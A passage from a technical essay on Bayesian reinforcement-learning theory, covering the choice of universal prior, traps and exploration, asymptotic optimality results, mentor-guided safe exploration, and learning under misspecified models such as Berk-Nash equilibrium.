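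One might say that the agent does nothing wrong, since it acts optimally under its prior, like the bird that refuses the second lever. The theorem is compatible with this view, and shows that giving every computable hypothesis some weight is not enough for an agent, although it is for a predictor.

### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural choice, its prior could be the one to use. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most ambitious attempt to find a natural weighting of machines. To see why the choice of machine matters, take an ordinary machine and a string s of a million random bits. The machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so random input produces s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). Now build a second machine that prints s whenever its input starts with 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the ordinary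 machine on the rest. This machine is also universal, but it produces s from random input about half the time.

The second machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because it has to be given s. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate, and used this idea to define a random walk over machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. Each bit changes how the machine will treat the rest of its input, in effect turning it into another machine. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each universal machine, these shares would be a natural set of weights, independent of the starting point.

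Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits. If all the bits are zeros, Mᵢ turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series at Mᵢ is 2^(−i), which shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has a probability of at least 0.288 of never leaving. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the series is a slightly modified copy of the one before.

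Stable shares do exist for some smaller families of machines. But relabelling all the outputs of such a family by a fixed computable rule gives another family with equally good properties, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller compares this to choosing how to encode the state of a box of gas as a string of bits, where different encodings give the same state different complexities. Müller believes every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet the same ambiguity, and so must fail.

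The theorem covers only this random walk, and the wider claim rests on the analogy with encodings. An agent's designer may also not need to single out one natural machine, since excluding the harmful ones is enough to avoid dogmatic priors. Müller's criterion doesn't obviously exclude them. It counts against the machine that favours s because s takes a million bits to describe, but it counts much less against a machine that favours a simple dogma, because that machine is easy to imitate.

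Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues still start their universal agents from a Solomonoff prior, which depends on a choice of universal Turing machine. Even if everyone agreed on a natural machine, AIXI would not be asymptotically optimal, because Orseau's theorem applies to every fixed prior.

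## Can more exploration repair a bad prior when some mistakes are permanent?

The agents that got stuck on a poor lever or a poor policy all explored too little. More exploration fixes this if an agent can recover from whatever it tries. In an environment with traps, however, a single action can permanently lower the reward an agent can achieve, so it can't safely learn which actions are dangerous by trying them.

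### Two buttons

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a panel with two buttons. One sends the agent to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 forever, and the other to hell, where it gets 0 forever. In world X, button A leads to heaven, and in world Y, button B does. If the agent presses neither button within a minute, it goes to hell. Plaut uses nearly the same example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

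Until the agent presses a button, it sees the same things in both worlds. It therefore presses A with probability a and B with probability b in both, where a + b is at most 1. Leaving aside the first minute, its regret is 1 − a in X and 1 − b in Y. The two regrets add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, however patient the agent is.

Kosoy calls a class of environments learnable if some rule for choosing a policy, given γ, brings regret to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches one. X and Y are each learnable alone, by pressing the good button, but no class that contains both is learnable, including the class of all computable environments. A predictor that gives X and Y equal weight and watches someone else press a button loses one bit and is then certain which world it is in.

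If a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads to heaven, the problem disappears. There is only one environment, and even an agent that knew everything about it except the result of the toss would reach heaven only half the time, so every choice of button has zero regret. Kosoy concludes that whether an environment contains a trap depends on which uncertainty one assigns to the world and which to the agent's knowledge of it.

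### A lever that breaks the machine

In a variant of the bird's problem, a bad lever B breaks the machine on its first pull, and neither lever ever gives a reward again. Lever A still gives 0.6 every time, and a good lever B gives 1 every time. With a prior weight of w on B being good, pulling B is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w, so the Bayes-optimal bird pulls it only if w is above 0.6. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor, whereas a more patient bird had a lower threshold when a bad pull lost only one reward.

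A bird with w = 0.5 never tries B and, if B is good, loses 0.4 per step forever. A bird with w = 0.7 tries B immediately and, if B is bad, loses 0.6 per step forever. A wrong prior can cause too much exploration as well as too little. A predictor with the same weights that saw what B does would lose a total of 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

Randomising limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If a bird pulls B at the start with probability q and otherwise never pulls it, its regret is 0.4(1 − q) if B is good and 0.6q if B is bad. At q = 0.4 both are 0.24, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Waiting doesn't help, because the bird learns nothing about B from A's rewards.

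The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a higher-stakes example in which two physical theories fit every observation so far, and an experiment that could tell them apart would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, so no minimum rate of exploration can be right for every prior.

### Where an agent can undo its mistakes

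Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a condition under which the Bayes-optimal agent needs no extra exploration. If the average reward of a single policy approaches the best possible in every environment the prior includes as the agent's lifetime grows, then the average reward of the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

The proof compares regrets. Write R(π, ν) for the regret of policy π in environment ν. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret under the prior, so its average is no higher than that of any rival π. Its regret in the true environment μ, multiplied by w(μ), is one of the terms in its own average, and the other terms can't be negative. Its regret in μ is therefore at most

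(1/w(μ)) × Σ w(ν) R(π, ν).

For the original lever B, which does no lasting harm, the rival can be a bird that tries B once. The rival's regret is 0 if B is good and 0.6(1 − γ) if it is bad. If B is good, the Bayes-optimal bird's regret is then at most 0.6(1 − γ)(1 − w)/w, which is 0.114 for w = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. A bird that never tries B has a regret of 0.4 in that case, so the Bayes-optimal bird must try it. The bound drops below 0.4 at the same level of patience that made a trial worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

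The prior weight enters this bound as 1/w, whereas the predictor's bound contains ln(1/w). If B can break the machine, the bound doesn't shrink. At w = 0.7, the lowest average regret any policy can achieve is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, whatever the value of γ. Dividing by the weight of the bad case gives 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, which is the amount the bird loses in that case.

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes, which have no traps. The agent also needs either no discounting or a growing effective horizon, which is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. Ergodicity alone is not enough. The bird's original levers form a single-state ergodic process, but at γ = 0.9 and w = 0.05 the bird never tries B.

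*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) discusses a discounting scheme with a growing horizon, in which the reward at step t has a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. At step 100, roughly the next 113 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight. By step 10,000, that share is spread over roughly the next 940 steps. A bird that discounts like this becomes more patient with age and eventually tries a harmless lever, however small its w.

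### Agents that never stop exploring

Hutter's condition fails for the class of all computable environments, and by Orseau's theorem no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class. Several other agents do achieve some form of asymptotic optimality.

The simplest method is to force the agent to explore at random. Lattimore and Hutter's agent for deterministic environments starts a burst of about log n random actions at step n with probability 1/n. Otherwise it follows the optimal policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. The probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent never stops starting new bursts. Over a million steps it can expect only about 14 bursts, totaling around a hundred random actions. The bursts have to get longer over time because some rewards appear only after several particular actions in a row.

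Thompson sampling (1933) uses the agent's beliefs to guide exploration. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, acts optimally for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. For the bird with w = 0.05 and a harmless lever B, each draw starts with a one in twenty chance of selecting the hypothesis that B is good. Rewards from A never lower that chance, so the bird eventually tries B with probability one.

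Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, meaning that the expected gap between the best value still achievable and the agent's value goes to zero. The weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing μ and following the optimal policy for μ. Another environment ρ can keep its weight only if it predicts well under every policy the agent keeps trying, including the optimal policies for μ and ρ. Each of these two policies then has nearly the same value in ρ as in μ. Since ρ's policy does at least as well as μ's in ρ, it must be nearly optimal in μ too.

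This agent also escapes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture ξ instead of the hypothesis that leaving π leads to hell. Once such a draw makes the agent leave π and it gets a reward, that reward refutes the hypothesis. But if the hypothesis is true, the same draw sends the agent to hell.

Even without traps, Thompson sampling can do worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, the first of 1,001 levers always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. At γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 10 units of reward over a thousand steps, compared with always pulling the best lever. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

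BayesExp, another agent that grew out of Lattimore and Hutter's work, explores when it expects to learn enough, meaning that it expects its posterior to move by more than a slowly falling threshold. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rare. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Unlike Thompson sampling, which tries only policies that would be optimal under some surviving hypothesis, BayesExp also investigates things that offer no prospect of reward.

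Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which uses the actions "up" and "down", covers only deterministic policies. It relies on there being a time after which the agent never chooses "down" three times in a row. An agent that randomises can keep doing so with a probability that shrinks towards zero but whose sum over time is infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents such an agent, called Inq, which explores at each step with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. Thompson sampling isn't, because after each draw it follows one hypothesis for a whole horizon, even if the first few steps go badly.

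An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not refuted. The optimistic bird tries B whenever w is above zero, however small. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the result in its title for finite and compact classes of environments. But with a million deterministic hypotheses, an optimist may have to refute 999,999 of them one at a time, whereas a predictor that weights them equally makes at most 19 wrong guesses.

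Exploration has limits even by these standards. No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the one the policy prescribes, much as Putnam's sequence differs from a predictor's guess at every step.

A horizon that grows too fast causes a different problem. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), then at step t half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. Searching at that point for a reward that appears only after t unrewarded tries in a row can be worthwhile, but each search takes as long as the agent's whole life so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with this discounting no policy of the kind they consider, computable or not, meets even the weak standard.

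### Trying everything, including what kills you

An agent that must succeed in every computable environment can't rule out that a dangerous action leads to very high reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalize this as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assuming that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning the agent's value does not approach the maximum.

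The first step is to show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable way of behaving for a finite number of steps infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent tried one of these behaviours in such a situation only n times in its whole life, there would be a computable environment identical to the true one except that the next attempt would bring a reward of 1 forever. The agent's history would be the same in both environments, so it would never make that attempt. In the altered environment, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value would therefore never close, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

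Suppose that some manoeuvre destroys the agent with probability 0.01, and that the agent keeps getting chances to try it. Its probability of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 per cent, and its probability of surviving infinitely many is zero. It can avoid destruction only if the chances stop coming. Cohen and colleagues then call it incapacitated, because an agent in the real world with no way left to destroy itself has lost most of its abilities. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents face a similar outcome if the chances come often enough. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption about heaven.

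None of this violates asymptotic optimality, because an agent in a trap still counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* acknowledges that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step satisfies strong asymptotic optimality.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable in a dangerous world. If so, Orseau's theorem is a weaker criticism of AIXI than it seemed, because a cautious agent should also fail to meet the standard that AIXI fails to meet. The dogmatic prior remains a problem, since it can keep an agent from safe rewards as firmly as from dangerous ones.

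Regret counted from the start penalises an agent for falling into a trap, so a bound on it has to assume there are no traps. Leike and colleagues do this with a condition called recoverability. Roughly, if an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the optimal one, the value it loses compared with behaving optimally all along must go to zero as t grows. Under this condition, and some mild ones on discounting, Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero. With a fixed γ the condition is very demanding, because the environment has to let the agent recover faster and faster.

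### What a small weight costs when nothing is permanent

Without traps, exploration repairs a badly weighted prior, but the repair can take a long time. In the earlier example with the harmless lever B, suppose the bird uses Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. If B is good, the bird pulls A an average of (1 − w)/w times before it first pulls B, losing 0.4 each time. The average total loss is 7.6 for w = 0.05 and about 400,000 for a weight of one in a million.

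Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the worst case for two levers with random rewards and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small weight w, the expected regret over T steps is at most of order √(T/w). The upper bound assumes that no single reward is vastly more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If the prior is good, with w close to one, the regret is of order √((1 − w)T).

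Liu and Li's hardest case for a small w shows where the 1/w comes from. The second lever gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses, so pulling it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The first gives a reward with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true hypothesis and 1/2 − Δ under the false one. The agent needs about 1/Δ² pulls of the first lever to distinguish the hypotheses, but it starts out pulling that lever only a fraction w of the time. Learning therefore takes about 1/(wΔ²) steps, and the agent loses Δ on nearly every step. Liu and Li set Δ = 1/√(8wT), so learning takes longer than the T steps available and the total loss is roughly TΔ = √(T/(8w)).

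Δ changes with T in this result, so it doesn't mean that the loss on one particular pair of levers grows like √T forever. Liu and Li find that a small weight w also hurts EXP4, an algorithm designed for adversarial settings that doesn't use Bayes' rule. Its worst-case dependence on w is the same as Thompson sampling's, up to logarithmic factors.

√(T/w) measures lost reward and ln(1/w) measures log loss, so comparing them directly is not quite fair. Measured in other units, a predictor's extra loss can also grow with the square root of time. By Hutter's earlier bound, it is at most about √(8L ln(1/w)) when the informed predictor's total loss L is large. The fair comparison is therefore between the factors √(1/w) and √(8 ln(1/w)), which are 1,000 and about 10.5 when the weight w is one in a million.

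Simchowitz and colleagues bound how much reward an agent can lose when its prior is slightly wrong. Their agent faces many tasks of H steps each, drawn from a distribution P, but its prior is P′. Let ε be the total variation distance between P and P′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For Thompson sampling with average rewards between 0 and 1, using P′ instead of P reduces the expected reward per task by at most 2H²ε. With ε = 0.001, that is at most 0.2 in a task of 10 steps and 20 in a task of 100. The bound grows with H² because at each of the H steps the two priors lead to different choices with a probability of at most about 2ε, and one different choice can affect all the rewards of the task. They also show that in the worst case the factor of H² is unavoidable, up to a constant.

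For a Bayes-optimal agent, a factor of H is enough. Any fixed policy's expected total reward differs by at most Hε between P and P′, so using P′ to choose the policy can lose at most 2Hε under P. The loss stays small even when a small change in w makes the bird give up on B altogether, because near the threshold the two choices are almost equally good on average. For example, if 14 per cent of harmless levers are good and the bird believes that 12 per cent are, at γ = 0.9 it refuses to try them and loses an average of only 0.0044.

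The argument for the Bayes-optimal agent holds even with traps. If 61 per cent of levers are good and the rest break the machine, a bird that believes the figure is 59 per cent loses only 0.01 on average by refusing to pull them. But that average is taken over many machines, each with a fresh start, so a bird with only one machine can still lose 0.4 a step for the rest of its life.

Simchowitz and colleagues say that a tiny prior weight on the truth is enough for very long tasks, because Bayesian algorithms should converge to the optimal policy. Thompson sampling does converge to it in bandits with a finite list of hypotheses. But Bayes-optimal agents don't always converge to it in general environments, as the dogmatic prior shows.

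### Forcing the agent to explore before it acts alone

If an agent can't be trusted to explore, someone else could choose its actions for a while. In an online discussion of Leike and Hutter's theorem, Kosoy proposed a "pure learning" phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it produce a variety of outputs. This works well for the original dogmatic prior, since a single rewarded departure from π is enough. Kosoy expected that all universal priors would lead to the same result after a long enough phase, though an absurd prior would need an extremely long one.

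Dai asked how the operator would know when to end the learning phase. A prior might give a large weight to a world identical to ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training short of blowing up the sun would refute this hypothesis. Dai argued that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, and that forced exploration may fail to rule out the dangerous hypotheses in a bad prior. A learning phase would help if the prior started out flawed but reliably became good after enough training, but Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior.

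A variant of the dogmatic prior supports Dai. Suppose the training phase lasts n steps, and the hypothesized environment copies ξ during those steps whatever the agent does, but sends the agent to hell if it later departs from π. Training can't change the relative weights of this hypothesis and ξ, so the agent is as dogmatic afterward as it was before. Describing n adds few bits if n is a round number. A predictor given the same training also keeps the false hypothesis, but drops it after a bounded loss when it later sees a departure from π.

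Kosoy replied that even if we had a formula for the right prior, a machine with limited computing power would at first be uncertain about what the formula implies, so it would still need a learning phase. That is a reason to have such a phase, but we would still need a way to decide when to end it.

### Asking for help

In a dangerous world, an agent needs information that it can't get by trial and error. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent gets this information from an advisor, to whom it can hand over control for a step. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the advisor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there, and its total regret is finite.

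An advisor can help the agent with lever B, which might break the machine. Suppose the advisor pulls B one time in ten if it is good, and never if it is bad. The agent hands over control until the advisor pulls B, and gives up on B if that hasn't happened after a hundred steps. If B is bad, the agent loses nothing, because the advisor keeps earning 0.6 from lever A. If B is good, the agent loses about 3.6 on average before it sees the advisor pull B, and has about a one in 38,000 chance of giving up on B. If γ is close enough to one, the agent's regret is close to zero in both cases, which no agent could achieve without an advisor.

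The guarantee depends entirely on the advisor. One critic pointed out that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so after the AI has changed the situation, for example by starting to build a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of the reasons for each action, so that an AI imitating the advisor would have to explain its plans there too. This was only an idea for a formal analysis.

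Cohen and colleagues extend the approach to all computable environments with an agent called Mentee. Mentee defers to a mentor instead of exploring by itself, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives positive weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

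In one experiment, Mentee acted on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

Mentee's theorem has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current position. With w = 0.7, Mentee assigns lever B a higher expected reward than A, so it pulls B as soon as it acts for itself. If B is bad, the machine breaks, but the mentor couldn't earn any reward from there either, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

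Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, addresses this weakness. It collects the most probable hypotheses until their combined weight passes a chosen level, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them. At a level of 95 per cent, an agent with w = 0.7 must include the hypothesis that B is bad, under which pulling B is worth nothing, so it doesn't pull B on its own initiative. Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also relies on a mentor, whose value it eventually matches or exceeds. Cohen and Hutter showed that, under an assumption about its hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before.

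Plaut describes a more recent result that counts regret from the start, so it includes the loss from falling into a trap. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen. Over T steps, both its total shortfall against the mentor and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than T, even if some errors are irreparable. In place of a good prior, Plaut assumes that what is right in one situation is usually right in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity exactly. Plaut concedes that exact measurement is unrealistic.

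Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor in 2026. Their agent can either act or abstain, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Acting gives a positive reward in familiar situations, but the reward may fall without limit as situations become less familiar. Because it can't fall suddenly, the agent can explore outwards from what it knows. For example, if the reward is 1 in the most familiar situation and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then acting at a distance of 3 loses at most 0.5. The agent's regret per step goes to zero. But the theorem assumes that each situation is drawn independently of the previous ones, so a mistake can lose a lot of reward but can't affect later situations. This rules out traps like the broken machine.

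Plaut and colleagues tested how well an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take control. The two best rules were to ask when no action had a high probability under the agent's policy, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Several more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help in a randomly chosen share of levels.

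## What happens to an agent when no hypothesis is true?

Most repairs for a badly weighted prior rely on the prior giving the true environment some weight, so that enough of the right evidence will make it the most probable hypothesis. If the prior excludes the truth, evidence can at best pick out the hypothesis that fits the data best. Berk's theorem identifies that hypothesis for a predictor watching a steady source, and it stays the same however long the data run. An agent has no fixed best hypothesis, because which one fits best depends on the data, the data depend on the agent's actions, and the actions depend on which hypothesis the agent currently believes. By acting on the hypothesis that fits its past data, the agent can produce new data that fit a different one.

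### A seller who never settles

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) shows that this loop can run forever for a seller who chooses between two prices and cares only about the next period's revenue. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a numerical version in which the prices are 2 and 10. Average sales are 34 at a price of 2, for a revenue of 68, and 2 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 20, so the seller should always charge 2. The seller assumes that average sales are a − b × price. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, but the seller considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5.

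Suppose the seller starts at price 2. The line with a = 40 and b = 3 correctly predicts sales of 34, so the seller comes to believe it. The same line predicts sales of 10 at price 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price to 10 but sells only 2. The lines that fit this result, such as a = 37 and b = 3.5, predict a revenue of about 60 at price 2, so the seller returns to that price, sells 34 again, and goes back to believing the line with b = 3. Every line that fits the sales at one price predicts more revenue at the other price.

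A Bayesian seller learns from all its past sales, so its belief depends on how often it has charged each price. Under the best-fitting line, the best price is 10 if the seller has charged 10 in less than 1/36 of periods, and 2 if it has done so more often. The seller therefore keeps returning to 10 and loses 48 each time. If the share of periods at that price stays near 1/36, the seller loses an average of about 1.3 per period, a small loss that continues indefinitely.

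### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo describe where such a process can come to rest. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that the agent takes action x, and let D(x, θ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of what follows x and the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D(x, θ).

A strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions. Every action that σ uses must be optimal under that belief, and the belief must give weight only to the hypotheses whose misfit under σ is smallest. A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs instead of best-fitting ones. With several players, each player must meet both conditions.

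In the seller's only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Under this belief, either price brings in 66.7, so the seller is willing to mix them. The price of 2 actually brings in 68 and the other price brings in 20, so the mixture earns exactly the average the seller expects, even though the seller underestimates the revenue from the first price and overestimates the revenue from the second.

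Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it converges.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the bird that never tries the good lever, the agent's beliefs are wrong only about things it doesn't observe. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent can also be wrong about the results of actions it takes all the time. Esponda and Pouzo formalise Tversky and Kahneman's story of an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instructor's words have no effect. But the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of a very good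 or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one.

If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the next one is better by 0.8 on average, and after praise the next one is worse by 0.8. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticise some good performances too. More data of the same kind strengthen this conclusion, even though the instructor keeps using both actions. An instructor who tossed a coin to choose between praise and criticism would find no difference between them. What an agent learns depends on how its choices relate to the other factors that affect the outcome, as well as on how often it tries each action.

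### When patience makes things worse

A sufficiently patient bird tries a harmless lever that an impatient bird ignores. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) show in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* that patience can have the opposite effect when no hypothesis is true. Their seller has three prices, scaled to −1, 0 and 1, and two hypotheses about the average profit at each price. The hypotheses, "low" and "high", are named here after the price each recommends.

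| Price | Profit if "low" is true | Profit if "high" is true | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

At price 1, the true profit is 2.3 away from what "high" predicts and 1.7 away from what "low" predicts, so the data favour "low". At price −1, they favour "high" by the same margin. At price 0, both hypotheses predict the same profit, so the data favour neither.

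A seller who cares only about current profit chooses price 0 whenever the weight of "high" is between 1/4 and 3/4. Since the data at that price don't change the weights, the seller stays there. A patient seller expects that learning which hypothesis is true would permanently raise its profit from 0 to 1, so it never chooses price 0. It swings between the other two prices forever, because each produces evidence against the hypothesis under which that price is best. The patient seller earns −1.3 on average, compared with −0.3 for the impatient one, because it wrongly assumes that one of its two hypotheses is true when it values information.

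In this continuous-time model, a seller whose profits have volatility σ settles when its discount rate is above 6/σ² and cycles when the rate is below that. More generally, if an agent's beliefs converge at one discount rate in this two-hypothesis model, they converge at every higher one.

The endless swings don't make the seller doubt its model, because a Bayesian who gives weight only to these two hypotheses has no third one to shift weight to. The noise can produce any series of profits, so the swings are improbable under both hypotheses but not impossible. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest reading the result as a description of what happens before the seller abandons Bayes' rule and rejects the model.

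Other forms of exploration can fail in the same way. Thompson sampling finds the optimal policy in many environments if one of its hypotheses is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) examines the case where none is true, and finds that beliefs can fail to converge because they influence the agent's actions, which affect the evidence used to update them. Patience plays no role in this result.

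### An overconfident agent

Learning that does converge can do more damage than cycling. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain of a false belief about its own ability. In one version of their model, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the agent's ability, φ is an unknown fixed fact about the world, e is the agent's action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match φ. For example, a policymaker might choose how liberal to make the drug laws (e) without knowing how serious the country's underlying drug problem is, with a higher φ meaning a milder problem.

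Suppose the true values of a and φ are both 0, so the best action is 0 and gives an output of 0. The agent starts with this action but is certain that its ability is 9. The loss is half the distance between e and φ, smoothed slightly near zero because the theorems apply only to smooth functions. To follow the process step by step, suppose the agent keeps each action long enough to learn its average output, infers which φ would explain that output, and then switches to the action that matches this φ.

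| Action | Output expected | Output received | φ inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| −6 | 3 | −3 | −10 |
| −10 | −1 | −5 | −12.7 |
| −12.7 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −14.4 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −18 | −9 | −9 | −18 |

The agent expects an output of 9 and gets 0. Because it assumes its ability is 9, it can only conclude that φ is −6, since 9 − 6 − 3 = 0, where 3 is the loss from an action that was 6 too high. It lowers its action to −6, which reduces its output by 3. It expected an output of 3 but gets −3, so it concludes that φ is even lower. Each correction makes the next action worse until the action reaches −18, where the agent expects an output of −9 and gets it.

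If the agent had been unable to change its action, its belief would have stopped at −6 and its output would have stayed at the best possible level. Acting on what it learns triples its error about φ and lowers its output by 9 per period. A larger loss for the same distance makes both effects worse. If the loss is 0.8 of the distance instead of half, the agent ends up at −45 with an output of −36.

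An underconfident agent harms itself much less. If it is certain that its ability is −9 and sees an output of 0 at action 0, it infers that φ is 18. It moves to action 18, expecting an output of 9, but gets −9. This shortfall lowers its estimate of φ to 6. At action 6 it gets the −3 it expects, so it stays there. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for this form of output, an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which it underrates itself, while an overconfident agent's loss can be any multiple of its error.

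In the long run, the overconfident agent sees nothing wrong, because the differences between its actual and predicted output have exactly the distribution it expects of random noise. It could discover its mistake if something forced it to keep trying two different actions, because it would then mispredict the average output of at least one. In the laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, the participants' behaviour supports the theory. Letting a biased person experiment and gather new information was in some cases counterproductive.

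### When do beliefs settle?

The stepwise account is a simplification, but the limit is the same for an agent that updates its beliefs and its action every period. Heidhues and colleagues prove that its beliefs converge to the stable value with probability one. In their proof, the values of φ that the agent has not yet ruled out restrict its long-run actions, those restrictions rule out further values, and repeating the argument leaves only one. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) later prove convergence for a wider class of problems in which states and actions vary continuously and one number can summarise the agent's beliefs. Nyarko's seller has only two prices, so it can't make small adjustments.

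Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that only "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Roughly, an equilibrium is uniform if the agent's action remains optimal whichever of the tied best-fitting hypotheses it comes to believe. This condition is needed because a Bayesian's weight can swing between tied hypotheses, as in the earlier fair-coin example.

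The weights in the prior can still affect the agent's long-run beliefs. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), a society is certain of a wrong value for one parameter and learns about another. Its beliefs converge with probability one, but the model may have several stable Berk-Nash equilibria, and beliefs can converge to each with positive probability. A prior concentrated closely enough around one of them makes convergence to that equilibrium almost certain.

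An agent can settle on a false belief even when its prior includes the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) considers a decision maker with such a prior who chooses each action by a smooth rule based on current beliefs. For almost every such rule, the decision maker has no chance of learning the truth completely, whatever the prior. As the actions become more alike, the data provide less information about the slope of the relationship between action and outcome. The estimate of the slope then moves less, which makes the next actions even more alike. An agent with a wrong model can therefore also fail because its actions become too similar, a problem that better hypotheses would not remove.

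### Planning against a fitted model

Engineers often collect data from a system, fit a model to the data, and compute the policy that performs best in the model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model that predicts the data well can still lead to a bad policy. The new policy may take the system to states that the policy used to collect the data rarely visited.

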